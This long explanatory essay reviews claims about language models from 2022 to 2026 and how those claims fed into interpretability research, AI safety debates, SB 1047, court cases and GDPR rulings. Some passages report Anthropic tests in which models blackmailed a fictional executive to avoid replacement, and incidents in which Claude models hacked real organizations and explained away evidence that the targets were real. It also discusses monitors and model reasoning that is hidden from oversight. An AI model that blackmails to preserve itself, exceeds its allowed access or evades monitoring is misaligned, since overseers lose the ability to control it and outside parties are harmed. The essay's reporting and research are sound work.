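The claim that language models fail at simple planning problems was true of GPT-3 and largely true of GPT-4. It is outdated for the best models since 2025. Kambhampati's group recorded much of the change itself. It called o1's score "a quantum improvement" and described o1 as a new kind of model, an approximate reasoner where earlier models had been approximate retrievers. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) set out the promise of such models as well as their limits in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*

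Even if reasoning models are classed separately, so that o1's results don't count against the older claim, the argument for that claim still fails. It was about autoregressive models, which produce each token from the ones before it, in constant time per token. DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download, works this way, and it solved 93 competition problems with random names. Because the claim was about what autoregressive models can do in principle, it also covered models that hadn't been built yet. The claim that they cannot plan by themselves was therefore false when made, even though the models of early 2024 provided little evidence against it.

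Kambhampati's practical advice, to let a model propose plans and have a reliable program check them, has held up better. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 rely on a similar division of labor. More recently, he has criticized how people interpret the text that reasoning models write before answering. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), researchers removed half of that text in one study and the models did almost as well. In a paper presented in 2026, Kambhampati's group urged others to stop treating such text as a record of thinking. The same caution applies to the finding that Gemini recognized four puzzles, because it comes from reading what the model wrote.

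LeCun has changed his position less. PPC Land reported that he again called autoregressive models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, though his slide now included the assumption that errors are independent. In a debate covered by The Decoder, he argued that fears of AI systems pursuing their own goals are exaggerated because language models cannot truly plan. At Brown University in April 2026, he said that large language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

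The compounding argument also never proved that fixing these models required a major redesign, because it relied on the false premise that they could not learn to correct themselves. LeCun's separate doubts about physical action remain disputed. In his usual example, a trip from New York to Paris, he accepts that a language model can plan the taxi and the flight but says it cannot plan the muscle movements needed to get out of a chair, which nobody can put into words. Blocksworld does not test physical control, because dropped blocks are not part of the test.

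## Claims that overstated what was known about models, 2022 to 2026

In November 2023, LeCun, whose best-known claims understate what language models can do, signed a letter that greatly overstated how well anyone understands them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had written it to President Biden. Advocates of safety rules often raise the problem that AI models are a "black box", meaning that people cannot see the logic behind a model's conclusions. The firm claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and it told a House of Lords inquiry into large language models the same thing.

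### The black box letters

Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to the Lords, defended open-source AI, models whose weights anyone can download, as "an unbounded laboratory" for academics. That part is fair, and much of the research described below used downloadable models. But people can have the weights without understanding them. *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, from the website of a book by the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant because they had put each one there for a reason, whereas nobody chose a language model's weights that way.

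The claim was false when the firm made it, and the firm did not specify which advancements it meant. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which Anthropic had published a month before the letter to Biden, was one of that year's most promising results, but it was about a small network with a single layer. A person rated how understandable that network's neurons were, and the median score was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project from the same year used one language model to explain another's neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

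Interpretability researchers objected. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team and helped find the internal representation of the board in Othello-GPT, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known that the statement was false. He called it "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Anthropic, which had more reason than most to advertise progress, wrote in an undated information sheet, *Unlocking AI understanding*, that "nobody understands how large language models work".

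Besides LeCun, the signatories included the economist Tyler Cowen, the programmer John Carmack and about a dozen others. Carmack later said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, also conceded that it was untrue. But Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page months afterward, according to *Lies and deception*, Lovely's article about the firm's campaign against California's AI safety bill SB 1047. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

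The Lords committee published its report in February 2024. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, the report dealt with open and closed models, the subject of the firm's claim. Neither Lovely nor Yudkowsky and Soares mention the committee or the White House repeating the claim, though they were collecting evidence against the firm and would have had good reason to do so. The evidence therefore shows that the firm made the claim to two governments, but not that either adopted it.

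A demonstration from December 2024, a year after the letter, gives a better idea of how far the research had come. At the time, language models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce collected the texts that most strongly activated each neuron in a small Llama model, and trained another model to summarize them in English. When they asked the Llama model about the two numbers, some of the most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, other dates, and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but pointed out that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

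### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Another overstatement began with good data. The full version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, solved about 80% of three-digit additions, while the next size down, with 13 billion, solved fewer than 10%. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases, in which small models scored near zero or chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and wrote that extrapolating from the smaller models therefore cannot predict it. Many readers took this to mean that larger models might gain entirely new abilities without warning.

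In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and each tenfold increase in model size raises the chance of getting any one token right by ten percentage points. If the errors are independent, as in LeCun's argument about compounding errors, the chance of getting the whole answer right is the chance for one token raised to the tenth power.

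| Model | Chance of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right, out of 10 | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

Scoring the same answers with credit for each token produces a straight line, while giving credit only for perfect answers produces scores near zero for three models and then a steep climb.

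A small test can make the jump look even sharper. Model 1 has about a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, which would make it look as if it lacked the ability. On a test with 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same thing in real models. When they scored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by how many tokens of the answer were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

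Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned in their 2022 paper that exact-match scoring could make a series of small improvements look like a jump. They doubted that this fully explained the jumps, because they had also seen them on multiple-choice tests, where the model does not need to write a long answer. Wei later replied that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and is no better off with a near miss. This is a good reply for many tasks, where the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters, even if it is a poor guide to what is changing inside the model. A plan for stacking blocks is useless if one step is illegal, and a developer who wants to know when a model will become useful or dangerous needs to know when it will get whole answers right.

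Later research also found jumps in performance that the choice of score does not explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. On some tests, the models did no better than guessing until their average error in predicting text fell below a threshold, and then they improved. This happened even with scores that give partial credit.

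Smooth curves are also easier to find afterward than to use for forecasting. In 2024 Schaeffer and other colleagues studied why scores on multiple-choice tests were still so hard to predict. Part of the reason, they found, is that a model's score depends on the probability it gives to the specific wrong options as well as the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong options change with model size in ways that are hard to predict. That result counts against the popular reading of the "mirage" paper, that abilities are predictable after all. The paper itself did not claim that much, and explicitly allowed that language models might have emergent abilities.

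The claim that abilities appear suddenly as models grow is ambiguous. Many scores that people care about do jump suddenly, but at least in arithmetic, the smaller model already had some trace of the larger model's ability. Whether developers can predict the jumps is disputed.

The claim reached policy debates quickly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), a proposal by Markus Anderljung and many co-authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, cited Wei's paper as evidence for the "unexpected capabilities problem", one of its three reasons for regulating the most advanced models. But its argument does not depend on the strong reading of the claim, because a regulator who sees a model fail a dangerous task completely has the same problem whether the ability is absent or has been improving below the level the test can detect.

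### One neuron, several meanings

Interpretability researchers confidently claimed that a single neuron in a model usually mixes unrelated concepts. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The best-known example, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* stated the general view that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

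The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. For example, a network might have two neurons and need to represent three concepts, A, B and C. It can record A as the activity levels (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit can detect A by checking whether the first number is above zero, since it is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C. This works as long as only one concept is present at a time. The network then loses no information, but a researcher who studies the first neuron alone will find that it responds to all three concepts and has no obvious meaning.

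If real networks work like this, researchers have to untangle them before studying them. They did this by training sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activity in terms of a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Much of the field's work after 2023 used such features.

Nick Cammarata helped establish the older view at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. The cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape common to both. In another famous case, a car detector seemed to save space by spreading its signal over unrelated dog neurons. This was the only example the researchers had published, and Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reassembles the car from those neurons. When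 he retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars, instead of packing unrelated things together as superposition predicts.

For language models he gives a rougher figure, from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B. He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity as separate "poles", so a neuron with a different job on each side counts as two clean poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. He thinks much of the remaining mixture comes from neurons branching out from a first meaning. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then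 "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

That example also shows why the 90% is hard to check. Someone who had not watched the neuron develop might well have called "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Cammarata says the figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak a response still needs explaining, and he asks readers not to rely on it too much. It is also not directly comparable with the 1.7% of 2023, because the models, the tools and the standard have all changed.

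A stricter test is whether a description of a neuron predicts what the neuron will do. For *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used these to judge whether a neuron would respond to a given passage, and was right 95% of the time. This test was easy because the passages it had to rule out were random text, so a description that only got the general topic right would do well. The agents also wrote new passages from the descriptions, which is harder to do well by luck, and these activated the neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues still concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

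Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned the older view before Cammarata did. In January 2026, their paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that one can trace a language model's computations using about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

Research at Anthropic suggests the two sides were partly measuring different things. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at what activates a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what the neuron then contributes to the model's output. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These concepts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts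 at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

The observation that started the argument, that neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, has held up reasonably well. The "John" neuron does respond to unrelated inputs, but a neuron could contribute one concept on one input and an unrelated one on another without ever contributing both at once. The old claim could also be read as saying that neurons are meaningless mixtures that nobody can study directly, which looks wrong for the models tested so far.

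### Readable parts and an unread whole

Some researchers online greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic moment. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) presented Nanda as disputing it, but *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, attributes to him the milder view that the work is interesting but does not much change the big picture. Christopher Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Hilton's figure is an estimate rather than a measurement, as is Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of less than a thousandth, which they admit they did not calculate.

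Hilton's underlying worry, that readable neurons do not add up to a readable model, has better support. Tigges and colleagues had found that their model could do without most of its neurons at any given moment. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activity they measured for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the same 2.9% rise is allowed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a person reading one description per second would need more than three days to read those for a single token in the largest model.

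The same study found that the 7.8% figure for the neurons Tigges and colleagues kept leaves out a part of their model that is always switched on. Including that part raises the share to about 18%. Neither figure shows whether each neuron has only one job, and inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim separately.

Cammarata has said that some people took the essay too far and that it is not a full solution. Nor does it show that the letter to Biden was right. Three years after Andreessen Horowitz declared the black box problem resolved, one of the most optimistic researchers in the field offered only "a working hypothesis" that the problem might be easier than people had feared.

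### What interpretability can do in late 2026

The largest teams have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems. Nanda was blunter in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Describing a study of how models behave when they suspect they are being tested, he called the pursuit of near-complete understanding "basically fucking useless". The study had succeeded by recording a model's activity on two contrasting prompts and subtracting one recording from the other.

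Anthropic's team followed a year later. Its long-term aim had been to break models down into interpretable parts and explain how the parts interact. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to supervise it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra reveals less than that of an earlier model. The team also investigates incidents in which Claude misbehaved, often to find out what the model was representing internally when it acted.

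The most promising tool turns a model's internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes in words a list of numbers recorded inside the original model, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented a situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

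This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a fluent description can still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other methods. Neurons are also proving useful, whether or not the theory of them is settled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap had an AI agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons for detecting harmful text. These neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it.

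Anthropic now bases some of the monitors on its working products on tools that translate activity into text. Lindsey thinks they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

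## How these claims entered safety debates and liability cases, 2023 to 2026

If a language model could never pursue anything, monitoring it for misbehavior would be pointless. Many people reasoned similarly from the claims about autocomplete and planning, holding that a language model only predicts words, that something that only predicts words cannot have goals or make plans, and that warnings of severe harm from such models are therefore fanciful. Writing in The Argument, Kelsey Piper disputed the first step but said that it "would, if true, be grounds to breezily dismiss" the warnings. She conceded too much, because the first two steps, even if true, don't show that the warnings are fanciful.

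### From predicting words to dismissing risk

The first step is right about how a model produces text but leaves out post-training.

The second step depends on what counts as a goal. If having a goal requires wanting something, as people do, a chess program has none. But in a weaker sense, a system has a goal if it keeps adjusting its actions until it reaches a particular result, as a chess program does when it answers each defense with a new attack until it wins. A system with a goal in this weaker sense can be dangerous, and nothing about next-token prediction rules such goals out. Much of the training text records people trying to get things done, so predicting it well can require keeping track of their goals. Models have also since solved hard planning problems, and one chose its rhymes in advance.

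The third step leaves out harms for which a person supplies the goal. Someone who wants to attack a water system may need only accurate technical help, whether or not the AI providing it has goals of its own.

A better argument for setting the warnings aside is that lawmakers have limited time, so they should first deal with the many documented, present harms of AI systems, such as biased decisions and false text, and hold the companies responsible. On this view, nobody has shown a model with lasting goals of its own, and a model's statements about what it wants are poor evidence because it learned to write from people who do want things. The argument requires no claim about how models work, so it could be right even if they plan, but it does depend on the evidence, which has changed.

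In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put models from several companies in charge of email at simulated firms, and some blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real outside organizations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the exercise recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything.

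The incidents therefore support the claim that nobody has found a model with lasting goals of its own, but they make it much less reassuring, because an assigned task was enough to lead to serious harm.

Anthropic also had to correct itself. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, treated the incidents mostly as operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had edited the record of the worst incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, and the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had made a version of the mistake that Bender and her co-authors warned against in 2021, when they cautioned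 against inferring a mind's contents from fluent text.

### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, reprinted parts of it in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* among its supporting research.

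The paper's four listed authors objected within days. *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, from Fox Business, reports that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and directed attention to the risks of "imagined 'powerful digital minds'". Their full reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, argues that AI's harms are already here and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It calls for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

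Their reply mostly makes a better argument than the one from word prediction, with which it is often grouped. It cites the 2021 paper on readers' tendency to imagine someone behind fluent text, and objects that talk of digital minds shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", which is a view about priorities. The word "imagined" goes further by presenting the danger as unreal. Readers' tendency to see minds where there are none cannot establish that, because a system without a mind can still be dangerous.

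This claim was public, but there is no sign that it determined any outcome. The laboratories did not pause, but they had strong commercial reasons to continue regardless of the claim.

### LeCun before the Senate

LeCun has used the claim about planning to dismiss fears of AI systems that pursue their own goals, but he was more careful in testimony to senators. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), written for a September hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he explained that developers train language models "to fill in the blanks". He added that a model learns to represent the meaning of text in the process, contrary to the parrot slogan. He said the models had "limited abilities to reason" and were far from human intelligence, but he acknowledged that bad actors would misuse them and supported the White House's voluntary safety commitments.

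In the transcript from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2023), another witness, the military scholar Benjamin Jensen, gives a plainer version of the autocomplete claim. He described a language model as "just basically predicting how they're going to finish their sentence", with no magic involved. That description can support either dismissal or caution, and Jensen used it to urge caution. He argued that intelligence analysts should learn to question a model's answers, or it would merely confirm what they already believed.

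LeCun's clearest technical error at the hearing was about privacy. Senator Ron Wyden asked who would be responsible if AI led to illegal spying on an American. LeCun replied that developers train language models only on public data, and that this left "no possibility of any kind of privacy invasion". This was false when he said it. In 2020, researchers had extracted a real person's name, address and phone number from GPT-2. A person whose details are on the web has not necessarily agreed to have a chatbot recite them. Wyden did not challenge or repeat the claim, and went on to ask about accountability in government.

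### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It covered harms that a model might cause or enable, so it applied whether or not models had goals. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

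Fortune (2024) listed LeCun, Andrew Ng and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li among the bill's critics, who objected that its language was too vague and that it focused on the models themselves. VentureBeat contrasted LeCun with Geoffrey Hinton, who supported the bill, and described LeCun as consistently arguing that fears of an existential threat are premature and could harm open research. LeCun's argument was the closest of the opponents' many arguments to the argument from word prediction.

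In a 14-page letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected that SB 1047 would make company officers certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury, that the growth of computing power would soon bring startups under the bill, and that auditors would struggle because no standard measures of AI safety existed. The letter didn't mention how language models work. The complaint about auditors is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the firm's claim to two governments, less than a year earlier, that the black box problem was solved. In *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024), Casado said SB 1047 was the worst of the many AI bills then under discussion because of developers' liability.

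Months earlier, Ng (2023) had made a more general case in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, comparing AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, so governments regulate weapons and not motors. Ng concedes that people can build more dangerous things with large motors, which weakens the analogy. If only large models can help with some dangerous task, their size is a useful warning sign even though it is not itself the danger.

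The table compares these objections with the reasons that Newsom (2024) gave in the *SB 1047 Veto Message*.

| Objection | Who made it | In the veto message |
|---|---|---|
| A model's size or cost is a poor measure of its danger | Ng, about such rules in general | A main reason |
| Rules should depend on how people use a model | Ng | A main reason |
| The bill's language is too vague | Andreessen Horowitz | Absent |
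| The bill burdens startups and makes developers liable | Andreessen Horowitz, Casado | Absent, except for a general concern about innovation |
| The bill disadvantages open models | Andreessen Horowitz | Absent |
| Fears of catastrophe are premature | LeCun | Rejected |

Newsom wrote that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also warned that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones or more so. If they are, the bill covered too few models, which is a strange reason to have no law at all, but Newsom was not claiming that the risk was imaginary.

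The governor's stated reasons may not have been his real ones. Casado said he had been "driving the conversation" about the bill, and the lobbying may well have mattered more than the motor argument. But the firm's letter and Casado's comments were about liability and startups, so even if the lobbying mattered more, the argument from word prediction does not look decisive. Its conclusion was at most asserted, and the governor explicitly rejected it.

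### Knowing human values and caring about them

People worried about AI have also made a technical claim that language models seem to contradict. The popular version is that a machine would find human values hard to understand and would therefore carry out its instructions in disastrous ways. For example, a machine told to reduce carbon emissions might wipe out humanity to do so.

Yudkowsky, Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long stressed how hard it would be to specify a function that ranks outcomes as people would. In October 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay that used GPT-4 as evidence against one version of this view. Anyone can describe a situation to GPT-4 and ask whether it is acceptable, and the answer is usually about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Barnett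 concluded that developers already had a rough version of the function, in a form they could question and use. He didn't think this solved the whole problem of making AI safe, nor did he think the institute had expected a very intelligent machine to misunderstand people.

Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always worried about whether an AI would care about human values, not whether it would know them. This distinction predates GPT-4. Rob Bensinger published an essay titled *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* in 2013.

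The reply is right about the history but does not fully answer Barnett, whose point was that people could use the model's judgments to train or check another system. Whether that works depends on how accurate the judgments remain when the other system searches for plans that score well. Suppose the model misjudges one in 1,000 situations. A system that searches a million plans for the best score will come across about 1,000 misjudged ones, and if the model greatly overrates even one of them, that plan may score highest. A model that judges ordinary questions well enough may therefore be a poor target for a powerful search to optimize.

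The claim that machines cannot tell what people value is outdated, at least for ordinary situations. No one has overturned the claim that it is hard to make them act on this knowledge, and people disagree about how far Barnett's point makes the problem easier.

Two months after Barnett's essay, Ng relied on the step from knowing to acting in his statement to the Senate forum. He estimated the risk that AI takes over and causes human extinction within 100 years by multiplying three probabilities:

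- less than 1 in 1,000 that a leading AI system goes rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity
- less than 1 in 100 that other leading systems fail to notice or stop it
- less than 1 in 100 that it gains the means to kill everyone

Ng's numbers multiply to 1 in 10 million. He presented them as a hypothetical illustration of the method, though he did believe the risk was vanishingly small. One of his reasons for the first number was that advanced systems are "already smart enough to know" that people want them to obey laws and do no harm.

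A model can break a rule it knows. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 rationalized price-fixing in a business test, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities also requires each probability to account for the earlier failures, because one fault can cause several of them. In the worst of the 2026 hacking incidents, the model's written reasoning would also have led one kind of monitor to conclude that the model's surroundings were simulated. Other monitors would have caught the hacking, so the second safeguard still had some value, but it was not independent of the first.

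### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A description of how a model produces text could affect how courts decide who is speaking and who is at fault. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters on the app Character.AI and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders before and after they started the company.

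In its *Order* of May 21, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go forward. The judge dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At this stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order contains no findings about how the model works.

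The stochastic parrots paper did influence the order, through its warning about how people read a model's text rather than its description of the machine. Garcia's complaint quoted the paper to show that Google employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The court used the phrase again when it considered whether Google could be liable as the maker of a component. The alleged defect was that the chatbots seemed human, which led Sewell to read too much into words that no chatbot could be accountable for. The court also held that Google's internal research on such dangers could support an inference that the company knew the product was defective. Later experiments on models' internal representations do not count against the paper's warning, because it is about readers.

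Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because its users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", because the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The company had compared its chatbots with video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection. Conway replied that the comparison depended on how the chatbots resembled them. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot, and the company had not developed a similar argument for its chatbots.

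The judge's phrase "strung together" is close to the parrot paper's "stitching together", and she used it in her own voice, so the court adopted something like the autocomplete description. That description was not decisive, because she ruled against the company for failing to develop its analogies. A more accurate description might not have helped the company. The judge noted that a chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights, which would be equally true of one that plans its sentences. The company would still have had to connect the words with human expression or show why users have a right to receive them.

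The free speech group FIRE tried to make that connection in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). It argued that developers express themselves through their choices in training a model, that users add their own expression by steering the conversation, and that the output contains both. This argument accounts for post-training, which "strung together" leaves out, and is better than the company's analogies. But it may be awkward for developers, because if a chatbot's words are their expression, they will find it harder to disown false ones.

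The law professor Eric Goldman was also critical. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, he called the judge's remark about strung-together words a sign of befuddlement and guessed that the defense would read "at this stage" as an invitation to try again later. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, as FIRE explains on its page about the case. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so the case never went to trial.

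### Walters v. OpenAI

Two days before the Garcia order, a state court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in one of the first American defamation cases about a chatbot. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link he gave it. When he tried again, it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the summary was wrong and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

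The court gave three separate reasons for its decision. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had just told him it couldn't read the document. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew could make false statements, but the court thought this would amount to liability without fault. Third, Walters had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages.

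The claim that ChatGPT only predicts words could have helped either side. OpenAI could have argued that nobody should mistake probable words for facts, and Walters could have argued that the company had knowingly sold a product with no regard for the truth. The court accepted that such systems sometimes produce false statements, but the outcome also depended on the warnings, what Riehl believed, OpenAI's conduct and the lack of damage. These reasons apply to one conversation, unlike an argument about how ChatGPT works, which would apply to everything it writes. Someone who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's false accusation would have a stronger case than Walters, even if the model had produced the words in the same way.

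## What regulators decided about data inside models, 2024 to 2026

Unlike the judges in the Garcia and Walters cases, European data protection authorities had to address what a model's weights contain. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis even for storing personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If the weights contain personal data, everyone who keeps a copy of the model needs a legal basis for doing so. People may have a right to learn what the model holds about them and to have it erased, which is hard to do without retraining. A company that uses a model trained by someone else may also have to consider whether the training was lawful. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR still covers the training, the users' prompts and the system's answers, but not the model itself.

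### Hamburg's argument from tokens

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper published in July 2024 by Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), concluded that "no personal data is stored in LLMs". Denmark's authority had taken the same view in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

The commissioner argues that the tokens a language model processes do not identify anyone. For example, the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") reaches the model as "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. In training, the model learns that, in certain contexts, "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, which would make "Mühe" ("effort"). The commissioner considers this a fact about language, not about Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers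 and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those is linked to a particular person or their property. In the commissioner's view, tokens and the relationships between them have no such link.

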